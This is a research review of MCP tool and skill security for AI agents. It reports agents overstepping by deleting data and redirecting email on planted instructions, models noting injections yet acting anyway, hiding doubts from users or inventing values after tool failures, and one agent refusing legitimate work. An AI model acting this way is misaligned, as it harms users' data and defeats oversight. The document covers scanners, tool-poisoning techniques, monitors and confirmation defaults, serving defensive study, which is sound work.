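The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common malicious skills are. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 16 in every 10,000. Among 10,000 skills at that rate, Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 would catch about 15 of the 16 malicious ones and flag almost 1,800 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 warnings would be correct. If 8% of skills were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub in February, nearly one in three warnings would be correct.

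A clean result is more informative. At the lower rate, it would reduce the chance that a skill is malicious from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 10,000. This assumes that attackers don't adapt, but they can run an open-source scanner and revise a skill until it passes. It also assumes that the count of malicious skills is right, but Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 and confirmed only 95.

On ClawHub, NVIDIA's SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills for which Yang and colleagues collected its reports. A host that followed this advice would lose access to nearly half the marketplace, probably for little benefit in most cases. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed with one another about 23,702 of 61,990 skills. *Context Matters* (2026) also found low agreement among five scanners across 27,111 skills from skills.sh.

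Xiong and Zhang then had two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. When the results are weighted to represent the pool of 276 skills they sampled from, the three scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. The reviewers were looking for any definite concern, including privacy problems, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table. The rates also come from a small pool of skills that had not changed since March, and may be different for the whole marketplace.

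The largest recent study of MCP servers is *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, and ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports of possible security flaws. The researchers then tried to reproduce the reported flaws in a sample of 100 servers, using an isolated machine.

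| Scanner, on the same 100 servers | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

These figures measure how often a scanner's reports were right. They don't measure the share of harmless servers it flagged or the share of all flaws it found. SCAN-MCP missed 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. More importantly for unverified tools, Zha and colleagues assumed that the servers' developers were honest and looked for mistakes that an outsider could exploit. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a scanner would catch a server built to steal data.

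The study also shows why approving tools one at a time can be unsafe. One server had a tool that ran commands but blocked dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. Neither looked especially dangerous alone, but an agent could write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file. The study confirmed 19 flaws involving such combinations, in nine of the 100 servers. In follow-up tests, using only the last tool in each sequence never produced the harmful effect.

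### Why a pin does not cover a remote service

Zha and colleagues analyzed copies of public source code, not live servers. The operator of a remote server may be running code that differs from the public source, and the host has no files to hash. A trial run has limits too, because a server can behave well during the trial and misbehave later, as in *TrustShiftProbe*. It could also give a reviewer honest results while treating other callers differently.

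A pin on a local plugin doesn't solve this if the plugin sends its work to a remote service. Suppose the designer installs a pinned mail plugin that contains only a few instructions and a server address. Its hash will match as long as those files stay the same, even if the operator rewrites the server's code every day. Red Hat describes longer chains, in which a skill starts a command, the command runs a script, and the script contacts an MCP server. The user agreed only to the original installation, and a pin on the skill would cover only the parts in its own files.

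The change need not be malicious. The operator might fix a bug, sell the business or start storing attachments with another company, and the designer would see no difference.

Remote servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested MCP servers on the public internet, measured 41.6% churn over three days and warns that its findings about particular servers may already be out of date. A marketplace that tested remote servers once a month would often show results for servers that no longer existed.

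The host can at least monitor the parts of a tool it receives. Metere suggests combining signed admission with a monitor for changed tool descriptions, much like the fingerprints Fogel recommends. The monitor would detect if the description of `send_email` was changed to request the designer's home address. It would not detect if the operator began keeping a copy of every invoice, because that can happen without any change to the description.

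## Can the model itself tell a bad tool from a good one?

When a host cannot check a tool in advance, the model is the next possible safeguard, because it reads every description before it picks a tool and every result afterwards. A model that reliably noticed bad tools would help even with remote servers, which pinning does not cover. But the tool's provider writes the description, and the model has little other information when it chooses a tool. At best, the model can catch attacks that leave a trace in the descriptions and results it reads, so it could not have noticed the extra line of code in `postmark-mcp`.

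### Orders hidden in descriptions

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). Invariant, a company that builds security software for agents, made a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read the user's configuration file and private login keys and copy them into an extra input field. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys in it.

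In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted one sent email, and a malicious one offered only the adding tool. This time the adding tool's description included a claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. The agent sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. It didn't have to call the adding tool for the attack to work. If the freelance designer had connected a calculator like this one, its description could have redirected the invoice even though the mail server was working properly.

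Later that month, *Jumping the line*, from another security company, Trail of Bits, described a similar attack. Its tool description claimed that the user's computer needed a special prefix before every command. The prefix actually let anyone with an account on the machine read and change the user's files. Claude Desktop added the prefix when it used other tools. MCP's safety principles rely on the user's consent before a tool runs, but a description can influence the model as soon as the host connects to the server.

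These were single demonstrations on the products of the time. They showed that the attack could work, but not how often.

### How often it worked in 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement in *MCPTox*. With help from language models, they wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, they placed one poisoned description in the model's context next to a real server's list of tools, then made an ordinary request, such as creating a file. The attack succeeded if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools to follow the poisoned description's instructions. The test recorded the calls that models proposed, not any resulting damage.

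Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The success rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed a detail of something the user requested, such as the recipient of an email, and worked 46.7% of the time. Attacks that added an unrelated step to a normal request, such as reading a login key before any file operation, worked 26.7% of the time.

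A low attack success rate did not mean that a model had recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, it tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these cases as failed attacks, but they would give a user little reassurance.

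More capable models were often easier to attack, probably because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning mode raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points for all four sizes of Qwen3.

### How newer models do

Some developers have since made a lot of progress. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026. They used their own 45 scenarios, so their rates are not directly comparable with those from *MCPTox*. They ran the models through eleven frameworks (software kits for building agents) and one direct connection to the model. The agents had real tools and a folder with a planted secret. An attack counted as successful if the agent read a planted file as instructed, or made a call that carried the secret or the attacker's address.

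| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's improved from one generation to the next, while Mistral's got worse. The evidence that models can recognize attacks is also better than in 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason. But in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

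The low rates may somewhat understate how often real attacks would succeed. The scenarios derive from published techniques, which may have appeared in the models' training data, and a real attacker can keep trying new wording. Wording can greatly affect the result. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from an older test into tool descriptions, the success rate fell to almost zero because the texts did not specify when the model should act on them. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how well the agents completed the same tasks without poisoned tools, so their results don't show whether the models that avoided bad tools also rejected good ones.

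Most of the protection in these tests came from the model. None of the frameworks inspected descriptions for hidden instructions, and nine of the 12 setups had overall success rates between 23% and 26%. The projects responsible rejected all five reports the researchers filed. The maintainers of LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that it is supposed to pass on MCP information unchanged. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls.

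*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studied tools that websites offer to agents, suggests that better models can solve only part of the problem. Newer models were harder to mislead in three of five attacks that relied on how a tool was described, but attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still worked at least 94% of the time on average.

### A server that is honest at first

A poisoned tool description contains an instruction, and models can learn to recognise suspicious instructions. In August 2026, Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the server leaves its descriptions alone and alters its results. The server returns genuine results until call N and altered results from then on. The researchers fixed N for some tasks and drew it at random for others. Each session allowed up to 15 tool calls.

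There were 360 tasks, divided equally among nine kinds of alteration and four areas: financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent received an altered result. An attack counted as a success if the agent's final answer used the altered value, and as a failure if the answer was correct or the agent pointed out the manipulation.

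The attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for GPT-5 (60.2%) and highest for GPT-4.1 (74.1%), with o4-mini, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash in between. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 70.9%, though only 1.5% of the poisoned descriptions in the other test succeeded against it.

The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models, first without protection and then with SHIELD, a monitor the researchers built.

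| What the server does after the switch | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Stops returning data | 94.3–100% | 94.3–100% |
| Simulates a fault in software it depends on, cutting the response short | 27.5–90.0% | 22.5–58.3% |
| Removes labels that mark data as private | 75.0–100% | 25.0–52.5% |
| Withholds restrictions on how to use the data | 70.0–100% | 0–75.0% |
| Returns real data about the wrong company, place or project | 79.5–94.6% | 69.7–81.3% |
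| Reverses a result, such as "pass" to "fail" | 67.5–100% | 22.5–50.0% |
| Changes values a little at a time | 68.6–85.7% | 37.1–42.9% |
| Tries to get the agent to read secrets outside its task | 5.3–11.4% | 3.2–11.4% |
| Collects secrets in small pieces through several tools | 0–54.8% | 0–39.3% |

The models mostly resisted attempts to widen their access or extract secrets, but they usually accepted false data. The three attacks that falsified content succeeded about 85% of the time on average, while the two that tried to reach secrets succeeded about 16% of the time. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to resist injected commands, but that models still take a connected tool's content as fact. They conclude that the main practical danger is quiet sabotage of the user's work.

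That seems broadly right, but the summary that attempts to extract data fail is too strong. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up secrets in 54.8% of the sessions in which the server tried to collect them piece by piece. The agents also often exposed private data after the server had removed the labels marking it as private. Those attacks required no suspicious request, because the agent did its job without the warning it should have received. It is probably more useful to distinguish attacks that require the model to follow an order from attacks that only require it to believe what it reads.

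### What a monitor can add

SHIELD sits between the server and the agent. It has no correct answers to compare against, so it uses the honest calls to learn what the server's responses normally look like. It then runs up to three checks on each later response. The first looks for suspicious, missing or empty fields. The second looks for unusual numbers, new or missing fields, and an unexpected number of records. The third uses a language model to compare the response with an earlier honest one. If a check finds a serious enough problem, SHIELD blocks the response and the agent receives an error.

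This reduced the average success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%, mostly because of the first two checks. SHIELD worked best when an alteration left visible signs. For example, it roughly halved the success of reversed results, but real data about the wrong company still fooled the agents 74% of the time. It also made little difference with code repositories, where the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Responses there are large and varied, so it is hard to say what is normal.

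SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls. If such errors were independent, a session with ten honest calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. SHIELD also fails closed, so when it blocks a response, the agent doesn't get the data it asked for and the user gets an error instead of a wrong answer. That is usually a good trade for a bank balance, but it may not be for a restaurant's opening hours.

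The monitor also depends on the server returning accurate results at first. If a server gave false results from the first call, SHIELD would treat them as normal. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a patient attacker could change the results slowly enough for each change to go undetected.

### Was it the honest start that fooled the models?

When a server stops returning data, the researchers count this as a successful attack in nearly every session, but no agent could have recovered data that the server never sent. The most an agent could do was report a problem, and an empty list of results often just means that there was nothing to find.

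What the agent tells the user still matters. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10% to 25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt, agents made up a value or a reason for withholding one. They were honest about the failure when the tool's response clearly signalled it. An attack success rate close to 100% does not show how many agents invented something and how many correctly reported finding nothing. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns of a related flaw in MCP security tests, where the label a researcher gives an attack can partly determine the measured outcome.

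Leaving out the sessions with withheld data doesn't change the main result much. If the other eight kinds of attack count equally, the average falls from 69.5% to about 66%. SHIELD looks better, since its average falls from 42.7% to about 36%.

The other, more serious problem is that the results don't show that the honest phase is why models accept altered results. Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that this phase "disarms" the agent, and that models would find the same manipulation far easier to refuse on the first call. Showing this would require running the same tasks with a server that was hostile from the beginning. Their setup allows for such a server, but they report no results for one and leave tests with different starting points to future work. The 69.5% therefore shows only that models often accept altered results after an honest phase.

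Other research suggests that models often accept false data even when a tool hasn't first returned accurate results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models search results that contained a plausible false answer from the first search onward. On average, the models used the false answer 68.0% of the time. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each used it about half the time. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure the effect of starting with accurate results.

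An honest start may matter more when an attacker wants the agent to do something unusual. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested programming agents on fake websites that gave useful, checkable help before asking for a harmful action, such as sending out confidential data. With GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, the attack succeeded in 85.7% of the test environments after five helpful steps. More earlier help significantly increased the success of the harmful request. *TrustShiftProbe* lacks this kind of comparison, although this one concerns websites and not MCP servers. The effect may come from trust, but the earlier steps may also make the harmful one look like a normal part of the procedure.

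*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) offers some support for the trust explanation. The more capable models in its experiments checked a partner agent's work less often after it had been reliable for several games, and more often again once it failed. This return to checking depends on somebody noticing the failure, and if a server returns a believable false figure, the agent may never have reason to become suspicious again.

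### Why "information, not orders" is not enough

Developers have given their models written rules about tool output. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude to treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results as information, not as commands it must obey. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, likewise gives tool outputs no authority by default. If a web page contains the sentence "forward this user's email", the model may tell the user about it but should not forward the email.

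This rule is a sensible response to prompt injection, but it is harder to apply to tool descriptions, because a good description often has to instruct the model. It might specify a date format or recommend a different tool for large files. Shaikh and Montaruli scanned 125 harmless descriptions for suspicious instructions and other warning signs and got nine false alarms. In six of them, the description had only referred to another tool on the same server. Their scanner also caught only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. The model has to judge whether an instruction is really about using the tool, and a rule about authority only partly settles that.

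A model can follow the rule perfectly and still cause harm if a tool gives it false information. Suppose the designer asks the agent to chase unpaid invoices, and an accounting tool wrongly reports that a client has not paid. The result contains no order to disobey, so the agent treats "unpaid" as information, as the rule requires, and sends the client an embarrassing reminder. The rule covers who may direct the model, but the designer needs to know whether the tool's answer is true.

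Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and asks for more scepticism towards unreliable websites. But a competent attacker will try not to leave clear evidence. Claude also does not independently know whether a particular client paid a particular invoice. It could only check with another source, such as the designer's bank.

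Models often fail to use the evidence they do have. All 14 models in Yang, Song and colleagues' study correctly named the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. In arithmetic tests, six models accepted wrong results from a code tool 40.2% of the time, but accepted the same results from the user only 1.8% of the time. The setups differed in other ways, but the models seem to have been much less critical of a tool than of a person.

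Some models noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models gave the tool's wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a problem 88% and 96% of the time. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that used false data warned the user. A host that relied on the model to report suspicious results would rarely learn of them.

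The researchers also tried telling models to be more careful:

- An instruction to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced the use of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, and of false arithmetic results from 40.2% to 30.4%. It hardly affected accuracy when the tool was honest.
- An instruction to compare results with the model's own knowledge reduced the use of false search results further, to 67.6%. But accuracy with honest search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, presumably because the models began to doubt correct answers.
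- A label marking search results as having low reliability, with an instruction to consider it, reduced the use of false ones to 70.3%.

A host could easily attach such a label to everything an unverified tool returns. The label would probably help a little, but the models in the test still used most of the false answers.

Using a bad tool can also be worse than using none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given misleading tool results could do worse than agents that ran through the same steps but got no evidence back. Yang, Song and colleagues' tests of four leading models show how this can happen. When a search returned a false answer to a question the models had answered correctly without a tool, they switched to the false answer in 33% to 40% of cases.

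## When a check cannot be made, should the agent proceed or refuse?

A check can fail for ordinary reasons, such as when the server that holds the list of reviewed tools is down or the host has no way to show the user a question. Reviews before installation and the model's own judgment will not settle every such case, so someone has to decide in advance whether the software proceeds or refuses when it gets no answer. Security engineers have generally recommended refusing since the 1970s, but most agent software proceeds.

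### The case for refusing

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for refusing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Engineers still cite its design principles, one of which is "fail-safe defaults", the rule that a system should deny access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that the designers of a large system will overlook some things. If access requires a reason, whatever they overlook stays inaccessible. This applies strongly to agents, because the application hosting an agent can connect to thousands of tools that its developer has never heard of.

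They also pointed out that people notice a wrong refusal much sooner than a wrong permission. If a host wrongly blocks the designer's mail tool, the designer will probably complain the same day. If it wrongly allows a tool that copies mail, as `postmark-mcp` did, the mail still arrives, so nobody has a reason to inspect the tool.

But refusing is safe only when doing nothing causes no harm. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about protecting stored information, which a refused request usually leaves unchanged. An agent can do harm by stopping halfway through moving a folder or an hour before a tax deadline. Makers of door locks call a lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power goes out, because people may need to escape a fire.

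### The case for proceeding

Most unverified tools are harmless, so a host that always refuses will mostly refuse harmless ones. Whether to proceed depends on the probability *p* that the tool is harmful, the loss *L* from using a harmful tool, and the loss *R* from refusing a harmless one. The expected loss is *pL* from proceeding and (1 − *p*)*R* from refusing, so proceeding is better when *L*/*R* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

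If 16 in 10,000 tools are malicious, the lower of the two marketplace rates discussed earlier, the threshold is 624. If a refusal costs the designer $20 of time, proceeding would be cheaper unless a malicious tool would cost more than about $12,500. At the 8% rate that Koi found on ClawHub, that amount falls to about $230.

This is crude, since a share of marketplace listings is not a share of calls, and the designer can only guess at the loss. But it suggests that a restaurant search and a bank transfer need different rules. The value of *p* must also describe tools whose check has failed, and it will be higher if attackers can make checks fail.

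A strict system also protects nobody who has switched it off, and users have good reasons to do so. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, all using GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks with misleading instructions planted in the files and tools. When a second model reviewed requests for permission, the agents passed 77.1% of the checks on their legitimate work, and the planted attacks achieved 29.2% of their aims. With automatic approval, the agents passed 95.4% of the checks, and the attacks achieved 95.6% of their aims. Because the reviewer was a model, these results don't measure how well people would have done. But they show what a user gains from automatic approval, and that gain is easier to see than the risk. The gain varied between agents, and Claude Code did very slightly worse at its legitimate work with automatic approval.

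Narrow refusals prevent less legitimate work than broad ones. In 40 trials with a project folder marked as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start every time, which stopped both the attacks and the legitimate work. Four other agents ignored some of the folder's contents but carried on. They still passed every check on their legitimate work, while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. A list of permitted commands reduced attack success by 48.1 percentage points and legitimate work by only 1.5. Cutting off the network almost eliminated the attacks it was meant to stop, but it reduced legitimate work by 24.5 points, mostly because the tasks needed the network.

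Saltzer and Schroeder also held that protection must be easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine. According to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on annotations, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, according to the same post, so it seems unwise to count on people choosing the stricter setting.

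### What browsers did when they got no answer

Web browsers faced the same choice years earlier. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a company or nonprofit called a certificate authority. If somebody steals the site's private key, the authority revokes the certificate. For years, many browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority's server, while the page was loading, whether a certificate had been revoked.

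Browsers usually proceeded when they got no answer from the certificate authority. The authority's server might be overloaded, or a hotel's Wi-Fi might block outside traffic until the guest logged in, on a page whose own certificate also had to be checked. If a browser had refused to continue, much of the web would have depended on a few authorities' servers, and users would probably have blamed the browser.

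In 2012 Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google, argued that online checks for revoked certificates (OCSP) were close to useless because browsers proceeded when a check got no answer. To exploit a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection to the website. That attacker can usually block the OCSP request as well, and the browser then loads the site anyway. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The checks also slowed browsing and told certificate authorities which sites people visited.

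Browser makers mostly removed the need for online checks rather than refusing to connect whenever a check went unanswered. In 2012, Chrome stopped most online checks and began to receive a short list of important revocations in advance. Firefox went further in 2025 with CRLite, a compressed record of revocations across most of the public web. Websites can also attach a recent signed statement from the certificate authority, so the browser does not have to contact the authority. In April 2025, the industry voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, so that a stolen certificate expires sooner. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, turned off its online checking service (OCSP) in August 2025.

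Given this precedent, an agent's host should consider who can cause a check to fail. If the list of reviewed mail tools does not load, the failure is probably a coincidence, because somebody who has slipped bad code into an npm package usually has no control over the designer's internet connection. A host that proceeds loses its protection only while the list is down. But in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, each server publishes its own signed clearance. A dishonest operator could choose not to publish one, and a host that proceeded without it would repeat the browsers' mistake.

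The browsers' solution also applies to tools. A host can store a tool's hash when the user approves it, so that it needs no outside server to check later whether the tool has changed. It can also let approvals expire, which limits how long an old decision stays in force.

### Two places to ask, and no rule for silence

In MCP, the host can prompt the user before it forwards a call, or the server can request the user's input through elicitation. Since July 2026, a server that needs an answer returns an "input required" result containing its question. The host shows the question to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The release announcement quotes a manager at the database company Supabase who plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

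The user can accept, decline or dismiss the question, but some hosts can't display it. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires hosts to declare whether they support elicitation and forbids servers from sending kinds of questions the host does not support. Servers must "handle" cases where the user declines or the host fails to process the request. The specification does not specify whether the server should refuse or proceed when the host cannot ask the user.

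Annotations might have filled the gap, because a host could use them to decide when to ask. By default, a host is supposed to assume that a tool without annotations can change things, destroy data and contact outside systems. But Model Context Protocol (MCP) acknowledges that hosts differ in how strictly they apply this default. When developers first proposed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it.

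*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database server in the official MCP registry with a tool that deletes an entire database. If the host supports elicitation, which lets a server put questions to the user through the host, the server asks the user before deleting. Otherwise, it deletes the database without asking. By default, the programming assistant Cline, the chat application LibreChat, and two software kits for building agents, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, neither relay such questions nor ask the user themselves, so an agent running on any of them can delete the database without the user's confirmation.

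Some server authors deliberately let calls proceed without confirmation. A server for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers, proceeds by default when it can't ask for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS has confirmation off by default because its author reasoned that hosts already ask before destructive calls.

### How often servers ask

Yao and colleagues measured both sides by reading source code. They found 29,242 GitHub repositories through the official registry, of which 17,554 were public, active originals in the programming languages they covered. They took the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so the designer's `send_email` would count.

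A program with fixed rules found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two language models then classified a sample of 366 flagged tools, with a third model resolving any disagreements. This process classified 269 as destructive. Two people independently classified 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58.

The five types, or tiers, run from no protection to refusal. The percentages are estimates for all destructive tools on the registry's eligible servers.

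| Tier | What the server does by default | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Doesn't ask or label the tool as destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool as destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| T2 | Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

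About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for tools with neither a question nor a label. The researchers listed every tool in 40 repositories, found that the first program had missed most destructive ones, and corrected the estimates for this.

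Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mentioned elicitation. Nineteen of them used it by default before destructive actions, for 168 tools in total. When the host could not relay the question to the user, 38 of these tools refused, 30 went ahead and 100 accepted a confirmation from the model instead. So even where developers had built in a question to the user, most tools could run without the user's answer.

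The people checking the labels thought some were too harsh, because a few actions labeled destructive, such as renaming a project, were reversible or harmless. Yao and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools, which would not change the overall findings.

### How often hosts ask

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents). An AI coding agent traced how each host handled an ordinary MCP call in a new installation, and a second agent from another company got the same results for the 20 hosts it checked. Only seven hosts asked the user before ordinary calls. Codex decided based on a tool's annotations, Qwen Code let a language model decide, and the other 32 had no approval step by default.

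All 16 software kits were in the last group. Their makers expect developers to add approval to whatever they build, and 12 of the kits provide a way to do it, so this is less careless than it sounds. But a developer who follows the basic instructions gets an agent that never asks for approval.

Six of the 11 coding tools, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, asked for approval before ordinary calls. Only one of the 14 chat and workflow applications did, a chat program called Jan. Coding tools have long been able to run commands on the user's machine, which may explain why their makers thought about approval earlier. But a chat application with a mail tool can also do serious damage.

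For 39 of the 41 hosts, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference to whether the host asked for confirmation. Some asked even without the label, and the others didn't ask even with it.

Two other surveys are broadly consistent with this. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub and found code for a blocking approval step in 37.2%. A larger share, 77.2%, let users enable or disable particular servers or tools. This control is useful, but once a tool is enabled, the model's request is enough to run it. One in five applications had neither control.

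An application may have approval code that doesn't run by default. Majeed and colleagues describe the chat application 5ire as asking for approval before each call, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. Either the step is optional or the code changed between the studies.

Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security features in each of 40 coding agents. They confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had a feature, and in 109 of these the user had to turn it on. That count overstates the problem because it includes automatic approval, which is safer off and was off by default in 26 of the 30 agents that had it. In the remaining 175 cases, users had to turn on the protective feature in 83, or 47%. Controls on MCP tools were usually on by default, while almost every read-only mode was off. For closed-source products, the researchers could not settle 53% of the cases from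 public evidence.

### What the models did when nobody asked

A missing approval step matters less if the model never makes a bad call. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model would make one, using a harmless server that stored notes in memory. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The returned list also contained an instruction to delete "tax records 2025", written in one of four forms, such as a note from the owner or an error message.

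The researchers ran five inexpensive models through four software kits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the tax records, while the other four models deleted them in 479 of 960 runs, or half. Including DeepSeek, the rate is 40%. Results varied greatly by model, with GPT-4o-mini deleting the records in 215 of 240 runs and Gemma 4 in only 10. The software kit made little difference. Excluding DeepSeek, each kit had between 105 and 126 deletions in 240 runs.

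In some runs, the server would not delete a note without the argument `confirm=true`. This gave little protection, because the model could supply the argument itself. Even when the planted instruction did not mention the argument, 127 of 169 attempted deletions succeeded. When the user had requested a deletion, DeepSeek, which resisted every attack, also usually included `confirm=true` in its first call without asking the user to confirm. An argument like this might prevent a mistake, but it isn't evidence that a person has agreed.

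Stronger models would probably have done better, since Anthropic's newest models had low rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. But the host's maker often doesn't choose the model, so a default has to work for cheap models too.

In one test, the user asked for "old draft" to be deleted, but Codex was running without an interactive user. It blocked the deletion on all three versions of the server because nobody was there to approve it, so the refusal stopped legitimate work.

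### Which change would help most

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. No person would have to in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications and 74.9% of pairs with all 41 hosts. These figures are close to the shares of hosts that never ask for approval, 64% and 78%, because servers rarely compensate when a host doesn't ask.

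The table gives the calculated results for the 25 applications if one side changed its default. The last column covers tools that the first program had flagged but the models judged not to be destructive.

| Default | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses | User has to approve a non-destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
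| Every host asks unless a tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions would achieve very little because servers hardly ever send any. If hosts asked about every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, most of the gap would close. The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools marked as safe, some perhaps by mistake. Adding the tools that the study's first program had missed raised the figure for all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%.

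This change would require users to approve 82.6% of the pairs with non-destructive tools, up from 32.5%, and people who see too many prompts may stop reading them. The 82.6% applies to tools that a program had flagged as suspicious, so it isn't an estimate for all non-destructive tools. Server authors could lower it by labelling read-only tools correctly, which takes one line per tool.

If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer, nothing would run unapproved, but 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal, mainly because 18 of the 25 applications don't relay questions. Across all 41 hosts, in 14.4% of pairs the server would needlessly refuse a call that the user had approved when the host asked, because the server couldn't detect the approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had been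 asked.

If every host relayed servers' questions to the user and every destructive tool refused to run without an answer, no destructive call would run unapproved, and none would fail because the server had no way to ask. But that would require changes to thousands of servers as well as the hosts, whereas a host's maker can add a prompt without anyone else's help.

All these figures count pairs and give every host equal weight, so a small chat program counts as much as VS Code. They don't show how many real calls run without approval. When the researchers added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share of unapproved pairs fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. That is about what we would expect if all seven ask for approval by default, although the researchers relied on documentation for these products. If most people use the products that ask, the share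 of real calls that run without approval could be much lower.

### When the server is dishonest

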